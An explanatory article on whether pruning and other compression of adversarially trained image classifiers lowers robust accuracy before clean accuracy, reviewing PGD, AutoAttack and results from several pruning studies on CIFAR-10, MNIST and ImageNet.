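# Why compression tends to cost adversarially trained networks robustness before accuracy, and whether robustness needs more capacity

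## Adversarial training, compression and the meaning of capacity

Adversarial training is a way of training a neural network so that small, deliberately harmful changes to its input do not change its answer. Compression makes a network smaller, so that it needs less memory, energy or time to run. Engineers who put networks into cars or cameras often want both, but several research groups have found that compressing an adversarially trained network far enough lowers its accuracy under attack before its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A common explanation is that robustness needs a larger network than accuracy does. Nearly all the evidence concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The usual test collection is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Studies also use MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand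 classes).

A classifier of this kind passes the pixel values through layers of simple units and ends with a score for each label. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that training adjusts to lower the loss, which is high when the correct label scores badly. Training uses the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Most attacks use the same calculation for pixels. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the picture in ways that raise the loss.

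### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that hardly perceptible changes to an image could fool a network, and that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that shifting pixel values by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record could change the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier.

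Goodfellow and colleagues also gave a simple explanation of why such tiny shifts suffice. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, an attacker who moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum will raise it by $\epsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so $n$ is 3,072. With $\epsilon$ at 8/255, or about 0.03, the sum rises by about $96m$, although no single pixel has changed much.

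The perturbation limit $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. On the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale, a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8. This measure of distance, the largest change to any one value, is called $\ell_\infty$. Some studies instead use $\ell_2$, the ordinary straight-line distance, which limits the total change but lets a few pixels change a lot. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example for a correctly labeled image $x$ as a valid image $z$ that lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and that the network labels differently.

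Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that stay correctly labelled under a stated attack within a stated limit. The attacker may always choose to change nothing, because a change of zero is within any limit, so an image that the network already gets wrong can never count towards robust accuracy. Every image that counts as robust therefore also counts as clean-correct. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as an exact sum of errors:

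$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Here $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the ordinary error rate and $R_{\text{bdy}}$, the boundary error, is the share of images that the network labels correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of a point where its label changes. Robust accuracy can collapse while clean accuracy holds steady, but it can never exceed clean accuracy.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation limit of 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so its boundary error is about 18 percentage points and its robust-to-clean accuracy ratio is 0.80. The 98 models for that setting average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, which gives a ratio of 0.61.

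### How adversarial training works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the inner part of the formula maximizes the loss $L$ over perturbations $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case loss over images, and the outer part minimizes the average over the weights $\theta$. Standard training is the same problem with $\delta$ fixed at zero.

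Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation, projected gradient descent or PGD. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Each step of the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves each pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction. A projection, written $\Pi$, then returns any pixel that has passed the limit to the nearest allowed value. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, from a random starting point. For example, a pixel with the value 100 may range from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive at each step. The first step moves the pixel to 107. The second moves it to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, and the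 pixel stays there until the sign changes.

After the last step, the training procedure updates the weights as usual, but using the perturbed image in place of the original. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, guarantees that this lowers the worst-case loss if the inner search has found a true maximum and the network is smooth. Neither condition strictly holds, and Mądry and colleagues justify the method by observing that the loss falls in practice. The method takes much more computation, since seven attack steps require seven extra gradient computations for each weight update, and it usually lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel puts the average drop at 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with standard models of the same or a closely related architecture.

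A figure for robust accuracy means little without the attack that produced it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. PGD can also fail outright. Croce and Hein point out that multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant leaves every predicted label unchanged but can shrink the gradient until the computer rounds it to zero, so PGD has no gradient to use. Their AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, one of which uses no gradients. They tested it on more than 50 published classifiers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

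Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where it fails. Some researchers therefore compute verified robust accuracy, the share of test images that they can prove the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. This is a lower bound, often a loose one, because an image may have no adversarial example even when they can't find a proof.

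### How compression works

Most of the evidence comes from pruning, which removes weights from a network. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) set out the procedure that most later work follows: train the network, remove every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold, and retrain the remaining weights. Accuracy is much lower without the retraining. Many researchers repeat the pruning and retraining several times, removing a portion of the weights each time.

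Pruning chooses a mask, which assigns a zero or a one to each weight, and multiplies each weight by its mask value. The best mask with $k$ ones gives the lowest loss, but there are too many candidates to test them all, so every practical method uses a shortcut. The simplest is magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveys 26 methods that try to keep a pruned network robust. Fifteen of them prune after training, and most of those use adversarial training both before and after pruning. The others prune before or during training.

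Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. This leaves scattered zeros, so the network takes less space to store but may run no faster on ordinary hardware. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or filters (a filter is the small pattern detector that a convolutional layer slides across the image), which leaves a narrower network. It is less precise, because removing a filter discards its useful weights along with the useless ones.

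Two other kinds of compression appear less often. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, for example as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. Low-rank factorisation replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 table holds a million numbers, while a 1,000 × 50 table and a 50 × 1,000 table together hold 100,000.

The pruning ratio is the share of weights removed. The compression ratio is original size divided by compressed size, so for pruning it equals one divided by the share of weights kept. Pruning 90% of the weights gives a compression ratio of 10, 95% gives 20, and 99% gives 100. At high pruning ratios, a small increase in the percentage removes a large share of the remaining weights. Going from 95% to 99%, for example, removes four of every five.

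Papers define compression ratio and compression rate differently, so readers who go to the originals need to check the definition each time. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) gives the example of a network that keeps a tenth of its weights, which has a compression ratio of 10 in one paper and 10% in another. In *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2024), a compression rate of 0.001 means that 99.9% of the weights are gone, so a smaller number means more compression. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues found that many authors use compression ratio for the share removed, which would be 90% for the same network. The paper recommends dividing the original size by the new size, which is the definition used here.

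### Four things that go by the name of capacity

Capacity is, loosely, the range of functions a network can represent. Researchers measure it in at least four ways, and a claim that is true under one measure can be false under another.

The simplest measure of capacity is parameter count, the number of weights in the network or, after pruning, the number that are not zero. Width is the number of units or channels in a layer. The two are related but do not change at the same rate. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each weight connects a unit in one layer to a unit in the next. Unstructured pruning can remove 90% of the weights and leave the width unchanged.

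The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures what a class of classifiers can do. It is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that, however one labels them plus or minus, some classifier in the class reproduces the labels. For example, a straight line can divide a flat sheet into a plus side and a minus side. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings, and a line can produce each of them. No arrangement of four points allows this. If the points form a four-sided figure, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, and if one point sits inside the triangle of the other three, no line can separate it from them. So the VC dimension of lines in the plane is 3, which is also the number of parameters that define such a classifier. For networks, the VC dimension and the number of parameters do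 not match. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves that for the common kind of network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers, the VC dimension grows roughly as $WL\log W$. A deeper network can therefore have a VC dimension several times that of a shallower one with the same number of weights. The VC dimension also does not take into account how large the weights are, and it concerns single points, whereas a robust classifier must be right on a whole ball of images around each point.

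Bits measure the information needed to write the network down. A pruned network takes more bits than its weight count suggests, because one must record which weights survived as well as their values. Consider a million weights at 32 bits each, pruned by 99%. The 10,000 survivors take 320,000 bits, and listing their positions takes at least another 81,000 or so. The compression ratio is 100 by parameter count but only about 80 by bits. Quantisation makes the ratio higher by bits than by parameter count, since it cuts the bits and leaves the parameter count unchanged. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) recounts two well-known results for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Pruning alone compressed it ninefold, and pruning, quantisation and efficient coding together compressed it 35-fold.

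None of the four measures determines what training will find. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out early on that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate essentially any function, including functions that resist adversarial examples, but that training will not necessarily find one. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, divides a network's error on new data into approximation (whether the class contains a good function), optimisation (whether training finds it) and generalisation (whether success on the training data carries over). A pruned network with poor robust accuracy could be failing at any of these. There may be no robust setting of the surviving weights, retraining may have missed one that exists, or the network may resist attack on its training images but not on new ones. Only the first is a shortage of capacity in the strict sense,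 but a curve of accuracy against compression looks much the same in all three cases.

There are two separate questions here. The first is whether clean or robust accuracy falls first as a network shrinks. This can be measured, though not easily. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviewed the experiments and found that some contradict others. The second is whether an earlier fall in robust accuracy, where it occurs, shows that robustness needs more capacity than clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues had already concluded from uncompressed networks that robustness needs more capacity.

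## The reports that robustness falls first

The observation dates from a short workshop paper, *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks* (2018), in which Wang, Ding and colleagues asked whether pruning makes a network easier to attack. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this. Their main network was small, with three convolutional layers and a final layer that scores the ten MNIST digits. They trained it for ten passes over the data, pruned it once by magnitude and trained what remained for another ten. They removed single weights in some runs and whole filters in others.

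They began with standard training. Pruning 98% of a network's weights left its clean accuracy unchanged at 99.0%. Its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 47.1% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a weak attack that takes a single step of the full permitted size, here 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Under PGD with a limit of 0.3, the unpruned network scored 0.3% and the pruned one 0.0%. A network with standard training therefore has almost no robustness to lose under a strong attack, so testing which accuracy falls first requires a weak one.

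The more informative experiments used adversarial training both before and after pruning. Wang and colleagues trained some networks against PGD and others against FGSM. On MNIST, the FGSM-trained network reached only 0.5% accuracy under PGD before any pruning, so the table below omits it. The CIFAR-10 results come from the paper's appendix, which tested a much larger, 28-layer residual network with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

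| Images and training | Pruning | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD training | none | 99.0% | 92.5% |
| | 85% of weights | 99.0% | 92.0% |
| | 94% of weights | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| | 40% of filters | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| | 65% of filters | 98.9% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | none | 87.3% | 47.1% |
| | 70% of weights | 87.5% | 47.3% |
| | 50% of filters | 87.3% | 47.8% |
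| CIFAR-10, FGSM training | none | 91.2% | 41.5% |
| | 94% of weights | 90.5% | 31.6% |
| | 60% of filters | 91.4% | 27.5% |

Wang and colleagues concluded from the MNIST curves that "robustness drops earlier", so keeping the original robustness means pruning less than if only clean accuracy mattered. They suspected that the pruned network no longer had the capacity to separate the whole ball of allowed images around each data point.

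On MNIST, pruning 65% of the filters reduced robust accuracy by 17.1 percentage points and clean accuracy by 0.1, a difference that is hard to dismiss. Pruning 94% of the weights reduced them by only 1.9 and 0.2 points, or about 190 and 20 of MNIST's 10,000 test images. The paper gives one figure for each setting and no spread over repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a difference this small is due to chance. Wang and colleagues also trained on both clean and perturbed images, whereas standard adversarial training uses only perturbed ones. Including clean images may have helped maintain clean accuracy as the network shrank.

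They described the results on CIFAR-10, the harder set of images, as showing similar trends, but robustness fell first only in the network trained with FGSM, the weaker form of training. Pruning 94% of that network's weights lowered its robust accuracy by 9.9 points and its clean accuracy by 0.7 points. In the PGD-trained network, neither accuracy changed much up to 70% pruning. Between 80% and 94%, they report, clean accuracy fell while robust accuracy was higher than in the unpruned network, which is the opposite order from the one on MNIST.

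Wang and colleagues suggested that a small network trained this way uses more of its capacity on the perturbed images and has less left for the clean ones. That is plausible, but they used a shortage of capacity to explain both why robustness fell first on MNIST and why clean accuracy fell first on CIFAR-10. If the explanation fits both orders, the order alone is weak evidence for it.

### One network or two

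A second report comes from the appendix of *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a paper mainly about a new pruning method. In this experiment, Sehwag and colleagues fixed the sparsity in advance and trained a small network from scratch for each combination of sparsity level and kind of training, rather than pruning trained networks. The network, which they call VGG4, has four convolutional layers and about 460,000 weights when dense.

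With 75% of the weights missing, networks adversarially trained at a perturbation limit of 8/255 reached 74% of the dense network's robust accuracy, and 79% at the easier limit of 2/255. Networks given standard training at the same sparsity reached 92% of the dense network's clean accuracy. Robustness reportedly fell more slowly in larger networks, such as the 16-layer VGG16, but still faster than clean accuracy.

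The HYDRA appendix compares two networks, whereas Wang and colleagues measured two accuracies of one network on MNIST. The 0.74 comes from an adversarially trained network and the 0.92 from one that had standard training. The comparison leaves out the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy, which might have fallen just as far as its robust accuracy.

Another study has the figures to make both comparisons on the same architecture. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at several widths, from scratch, with standard and with adversarial training. Going from full width to one sixteenth had these effects:

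| Training | Accuracy measured | Full width | One sixteenth | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean | 94.80% | 84.23% | 0.89 |
| Adversarial | clean | 82.71% | 57.16% | 0.69 |
| Adversarial | robust | 49.31% | 34.40% | 0.70 |

The first and last rows reproduce the HYDRA pattern, with 0.89 against 0.70. The last two rows, which describe the same networks, show no gap. Shrinking hurt adversarially trained networks much more than standard ones, but it reduced their clean and robust accuracy in equal proportion.

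The main results of Sehwag and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained sparse versions of VGG16 from scratch with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With 90% of the weights missing, the network kept 0.90 of the dense network's clean accuracy and 0.88 of its robust accuracy. With 99% missing, it kept 0.42 of the clean accuracy and 0.47 of the robust accuracy, so clean accuracy had fallen proportionally more.

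Comparing training regimes shows how much worse adversarial training as a whole works in a small network, which is fairly direct evidence about whether robust classifiers need to be larger. Only a comparison within one network shows which of its accuracies falls first. The two findings are separate, so the first could hold even if the second did not.

### The critical compression ratio

In a 2023 review, Pavlitska and colleagues concluded that past a critical compression ratio, robustness decreases before accuracy does, and that researchers had observed this "relatively consistently".

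The review gives no value for the critical ratio and no rule for finding it. Finding it requires a tolerance, the largest drop that doesn't count as a fall, and the answer can depend on the tolerance chosen. When single weights are pruned from the PGD-trained MNIST network, a tolerance of one percentage point puts the critical ratio for robust accuracy between 6.7 (85% pruning) and 16.7 (94% pruning), while clean accuracy is still within the tolerance at 16.7. With a tolerance of two points, neither accuracy has fallen at 16.7.

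The evidence that robustness generally falls first is also thinner than the number of reviewed papers suggests. Pavlitska and colleagues list eight studies of pruning and six of quantisation, and the quantisation results are mixed, with no common threshold. Among the pruning studies, they explicitly describe robustness falling before accuracy in the one by Wang and colleagues, but they also write that this paper was not published because its experimental evidence was not well enough grounded.

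Two of the eight pruning studies used standard training only. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) warned in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* that robustness may drop sharply before clean accuracy when pruning goes too far, but they did not test with PGD. Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, used FGSM as their only gradient-based attack. Their other tests blurred the images, changed the contrast or covered the centre with a black square, and none of these searches for the worst change within a limit. Their results vary by network. Pruning filters from a 56-layer residual network raised its accuracy under FGSM by 3.68 points and its clean accuracy by 0.60. In VGG16, it lowered accuracy under FGSM by 2.21 points and raised clean accuracy by 0.89. Since networks with standard training score close to zero under PGD, neither study provides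 much evidence about whether robustness falls before accuracy in a network that was robust to begin with.

The method in a third study skips part of the computation for some images, which saves time but, as Pavlitska and colleagues point out, does not make the network smaller. A fourth study, *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2020), did use adversarial training and PGD. It found that sparse weights improved robustness, which does not fit the general pattern. This group is different from the one behind the workshop paper, and the review covers the later journal version of their work.

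That leaves four studies that report clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD for adversarially trained networks at several sizes. They are the 2018 workshop paper and the papers by Ye and colleagues, Sehwag and colleagues, and Gui, Wang and colleagues. The last of these, *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019), introduced ATMC, a method that prunes, factorises and quantises a network during adversarial training. Gui and colleagues plotted both accuracies against the compression ratio for four image datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

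The table below compares results from the three later studies. Each entry is the accuracy after compression divided by the accuracy at the starting point, the same kind of fraction that the HYDRA appendix uses.

| Study | Network and images | Compression | Clean accuracy kept | Robust accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | LeNet, MNIST | 15 of every 16 filters pruned | 0.97 | 0.93 |
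| | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 15 of every 16 filters pruned | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 15 of every 16 filters pruned | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 95% of weights, by magnitude | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| | ResNet50, ImageNet | 95% of weights, by magnitude | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Gui and colleagues | ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | from 99.5% to 99.9% pruning | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| | ResNet101, CIFAR-10 | from 99.5% to 99.92% pruning | 0.81 | 0.70 |
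| | WideResNet, SVHN | from 99% to 99.9% pruning, 8-bit weights | 0.83 | 0.58 |

In five of the eight rows, robust accuracy loses clearly more of its starting value than clean accuracy does. In two the losses are about equal, and in one, LeNet on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy loses much more. Ye and colleagues used the same pruning method in all three of their rows, so the method alone can't account for the differences between them. The LeNet pattern also appears with less extreme pruning. When they pruned that network to half its width, its clean accuracy fell from 74.91% to 71.93%, while its robust accuracy rose slightly, from 38.65% to 39.00%.

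The tables behind the three rows from Gui and colleagues begin with networks that have already lost at least 99% of their weights, so they can't show which accuracy fell first. For earlier compression, the only evidence under PGD is the plotted curves and a remark in the text that the gap between clean and robust accuracy was smaller in ATMC-compressed networks than in the originals. A smaller gap means that clean accuracy had lost more percentage points than robust accuracy.

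Sehwag and colleagues did the most to rule out a weak attack as the cause of their result. They ran PGD for 50 steps from ten starting points and checked some networks with AutoAttack. Pruning 95% of the weights of VGG16 with their own method lowered clean accuracy from 82.7% to 78.9%. Robust accuracy fell from 51.9% to 48.7% under PGD and from 48.3% to 44.8% under AutoAttack. The network kept 95% of its original clean accuracy, compared with 94% of its robust accuracy under PGD and 93% under AutoAttack. Robustness fell proportionally more, as expected, but the difference was only one or two percentage points.

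Few other pruning papers include such a check. In a survey more recent than the review, Piras and colleagues found that nine of 26 methods had been tested by their designers with AutoAttack. Most of the others were tested mainly with PGD, in three cases with fewer than ten steps. HYDRA was the only one tested at several perturbation limits. The papers used such different networks, images and attacks that Piras and colleagues could not compare the published figures, so they retested the available methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

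This can affect whether robustness appears to fall before accuracy. If pruning makes a network's gradients less useful to PGD, a short attack will miss more adversarial examples in the pruned network than in the original, and robustness will seem to fall less than it does. If pruning makes the gradients more useful, the same attack will exaggerate the fall.

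## Whether robustness still falls first under other measures

Which of the two accuracies falls first can depend on how one defines a fall. HYDRA's results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 are a good test because Sehwag and colleagues pruned the same adversarially trained network to three sizes and measured both accuracies at each size. The attack used 50 steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255. The table gives each loss in percentage points and as a share of the unpruned network's accuracy.

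| Pruning | Clean | Robust | Points lost (clean / robust) | Share lost (clean / robust) | Robust-to-clean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.7% | 51.9% | | | 0.628 |
| 90% | 80.5% | 49.5% | 2.2 / 2.4 | 2.7% / 4.6% | 0.615 |
| 95% | 78.9% | 48.7% | 3.8 / 3.2 | 4.6% / 6.2% | 0.617 |
| 99% | 73.2% | 41.7% | 9.5 / 10.2 | 11.5% / 19.7% | 0.570 |

Suppose an engineer tolerates a 5% relative loss in each measure, so clean accuracy may drop to 78.6% and robust accuracy to 49.3%. Both are within tolerance at 90% pruning. At 95% pruning, robust accuracy is below its limit and clean accuracy is still just above its limit. The critical compression ratio is therefore between 10 and 20 for robust accuracy and between 20 and 100 for clean accuracy, so robustness fails first.

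If the tolerance is 3.5 percentage points for each measure, the floors become 79.2% for clean accuracy and 48.4% for robust accuracy. At 95% pruning, clean accuracy has fallen below its floor but robust accuracy has not. This reverses the order, although the networks and the attack are the same. With a tolerance of 2.3 or 10 points, robustness fails first.

These verdicts depend on differences of a few tenths of a point, and Sehwag and colleagues don't report how much the results for these networks vary over repeated runs. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of up to 1.4 points for the robust accuracy of HYDRA-pruned networks on CIFAR-10, so a second run could easily give a different order.

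A critical ratio is also well defined only if accuracy crosses the tolerance once and stays below it. In one of the S2AP experiments, a wide residual network trained on SVHN had 42.4% robust accuracy before pruning. After pruning with HYDRA, it had 43.0% at 80% pruning, 36.3% at 90%, 44.0% at 95% and 31.2% at 99%. With a 5% tolerance, the network fails at 90%, passes at 95% and fails again at 99%, so it has no single critical ratio. At milder pruning, there may be no drop in either standard or robust accuracy, so neither falls first. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, both stay fairly stable up to 80% pruning after the network is retrained.

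Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (*Lost in Pruning*, 2021) had already defined a similar quantity, the prune potential, which is the largest pruning ratio at which a network keeps its original performance on a given task. They tested pruned networks on images altered by random noise, simulated weather, or changes in contrast and brightness, and found that the prune potential varied widely between tests. None of these tests involved an attacker, but they also suggest that a network that has kept its clean accuracy may already perform worse on other inputs.

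### Shares and percentage points

A little algebra shows what the two measures have to do with each other. Let $C_0$ and $R_0$ be clean and robust accuracy before compression, and $C$ and $R$ the same accuracies afterwards. Robust accuracy has lost the larger share of its starting value when $R/R_0 < C/C_0$. Multiplying both sides by $R_0/C$ gives

$$\frac{R}{C} < \frac{R_0}{C_0}$$

So robust accuracy falls faster in relative terms exactly when the robust-to-clean ratio falls. In percentage points the condition is different:

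$$R_0 - R > C_0 - C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad C - R > C_0 - R_0$$

Measured in percentage points, robust accuracy falls faster than standard accuracy when the gap between them, called the boundary error, grows. For HYDRA's VGG16, the gap is 30.8 points before pruning and 31.0, 30.2 and 31.5 points at successive levels of pruning, so it hardly changes even as the network shrinks a hundredfold.

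Because robust accuracy starts lower than clean accuracy, losing the same number of points from each removes a larger share of robust accuracy. If a network with 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy loses five points from each, it loses 6.0% of its clean accuracy and 9.6% of its robust accuracy. The network need not have become more vulnerable to attack. Ordinary mistakes on images it used to classify robustly lower both accuracies equally, which is enough to reduce the ratio of robust to clean accuracy.

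The ratio is still useful to someone deciding how far to trust a correct answer, because it is the share of correctly labelled images that stay correctly labelled under attack. But a falling ratio is weaker evidence that compression especially harms robustness than a growing gap would be.

The choice of measure matters for other networks too. For their benchmark, Piras and colleagues pruned two networks with each of several methods and tested the pruned networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. For five methods, they also tested the unpruned starting networks, so both measures can be calculated. The table gives the losses at 99% pruning. RADMM is Ye and colleagues' method, and HARP comes from *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*.

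| Method | Network | Points lost (clean / robust) | Fraction kept (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | ResNet18 | 7.9 / 7.2 | 0.90 / 0.84 |
| | VGG16 | 17.0 / 10.3 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| HYDRA | ResNet18 | 7.1 / 8.1 | 0.91 / 0.83 |
| | VGG16 | 7.5 / 7.2 | 0.90 / 0.83 |
| HARP | ResNet18 | −1.8 / 4.0 | 1.02 / 0.92 |
| | VGG16 | 0.8 / 3.1 | 0.99 / 0.93 |
| MAD | ResNet18 | 21.4 / 14.2 | 0.73 / 0.67 |
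| | VGG16 | 32.7 / 14.4 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| PwoA | ResNet18 | 5.0 / 20.5 | 0.94 / 0.59 |
| | VGG16 | 21.8 / 29.7 | 0.73 / 0.34 |

Robust accuracy loses a larger share of its starting value than clean accuracy in nine of the ten rows, but it loses more percentage points in only five. The one row where it doesn't lose the larger share is a MAD entry. This is also the least reliable row, because Piras and colleagues could not reproduce MAD's published CIFAR-10 results and fell about five points short. PwoA loses the most robustness, perhaps because it retrains the pruned network to imitate a robust one without using adversarial examples. Only HARP keeps clean accuracy almost intact in both networks while robust accuracy falls.

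### ImageNet and verified training

On ImageNet, Sehwag and colleagues pruned a 50-layer residual network with HYDRA and attacked it with perturbations of up to 4/255. Clean accuracy fell from 60.2% to 47.1% at 95% pruning and to 31.5% at 99%. Robust accuracy fell from 32.0% to 21.4% at 95% and to 13.0% at 99%. At 99% pruning, the network kept 52% of its clean accuracy and 41% of its robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell by more percentage points (28.7, against 19.0 for robust accuracy).

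Measuring losses in percentage points is also biased, because an accuracy that starts at 32% can't lose more than 32 points. The same paper also reports top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five highest-scoring ones. Both accuracies then start higher (82.4% clean and 61.1% robust), and at 99% pruning clean accuracy has lost 26.2 points and robust accuracy 29.9. Which accuracy loses more points therefore depends on whether one label or five are counted, but robust accuracy loses a larger share of its starting value either way.

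Piras and colleagues extended the S2AP experiments to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They know of no earlier adversarial pruning experiment on one. As HYDRA pruning increased from 20% to 50%, the transformer's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 63.9% to 63.0% and its robust accuracy from 26.5% to 24.7%. Robustness fell faster by either measure, but the 1.7-point loss is only a little larger than the spread between runs of some other HYDRA-pruned networks.

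Networks trained for provable robustness behave differently. Sehwag and colleagues pruned networks trained with three such methods. CROWN-IBP and MixTrain both compute bounds on how much a network's scores can change when the pixels change, and train the network to keep the correct label's score highest within those bounds. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. The limit on pixel changes was 2/255 for the first two methods, and smoothing used an $\ell_2$ limit chosen to cover 2/255. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at 99% pruning.

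| Training | Network | Clean / verified before | Clean / verified after | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | CNN-small | 53.3% / 42.0% | 34.6% / 29.5% | 0.65 / 0.70 |
| | CNN-large | 58.0% / 45.5% | 47.7% / 39.4% | 0.82 / 0.87 |
| MixTrain | CNN-small | 62.5% / 46.8% | 27.0% / 24.9% | 0.43 / 0.53 |
| | CNN-large | 63.8% / 47.7% | 42.7% / 35.3% | 0.67 / 0.74 |
| Smoothing | VGG16 | 82.1% / 61.1% | 77.1% / 54.4% | 0.94 / 0.89 |
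| | WideResNet | 85.7% / 63.3% | 78.2% / 56.0% | 0.91 / 0.88 |

With CROWN-IBP and MixTrain, clean accuracy falls faster than robustness even in relative terms, whereas with smoothing, robustness has the larger relative drop. The methods differ in too many ways to single out a cause. CNN-small has 210,000 weights, of which 99% pruning leaves about 2,100, while CNN-large has 2.5 million and VGG16 has 15.3 million.

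Verified accuracy is also only a lower bound. True robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under a perfect attack, lies between verified and clean accuracy. For CNN-small under CROWN-IBP, that range was 42.0% to 53.3% before pruning and 29.5% to 34.6% afterwards. The fraction of true robust accuracy kept could therefore be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.82, compared with 0.65 for clean accuracy. If pruning made the network easier to verify, verified accuracy could have fallen by a smaller fraction than true robust accuracy did.

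The order must eventually reverse for a simpler reason. A network that gives every picture the same label scores 10% on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy is also 10% because no perturbation can change its answer. Clean accuracy has then lost more by either measure, because it started higher and ended in the same place. Magnitude pruning at 99% caused this collapse in CNN-small trained with MixTrain, leaving both accuracies at 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and at 19.6% on SVHN, the share of the most common digit. The claim that robustness falls first can therefore apply only between mild pruning and collapse.

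### Before retraining, and compared with standard training

Most pruning experiments retrain the network before testing it, so they measure the combined effect of pruning and retraining. In *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of pruning alone. They removed the smallest weights from adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and, without retraining, tested the networks with ten steps of PGD. They concluded that robustness is almost as stable as clean accuracy, with similar percentage losses.

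Their own figures fit that description only loosely. In VGG16, robust accuracy had dropped by 5% of its starting value at 49% pruning, and clean accuracy had dropped by the same proportion at 59%. When they removed whole filters, these levels were 28% and 34%. The gap was much larger in a wide residual network. With half its weights removed, clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.9%, a relative loss of 5%, while robust accuracy fell from 42.6% to 33.4%, a relative loss of 22%. At 90% pruning, neither network did better than guessing.

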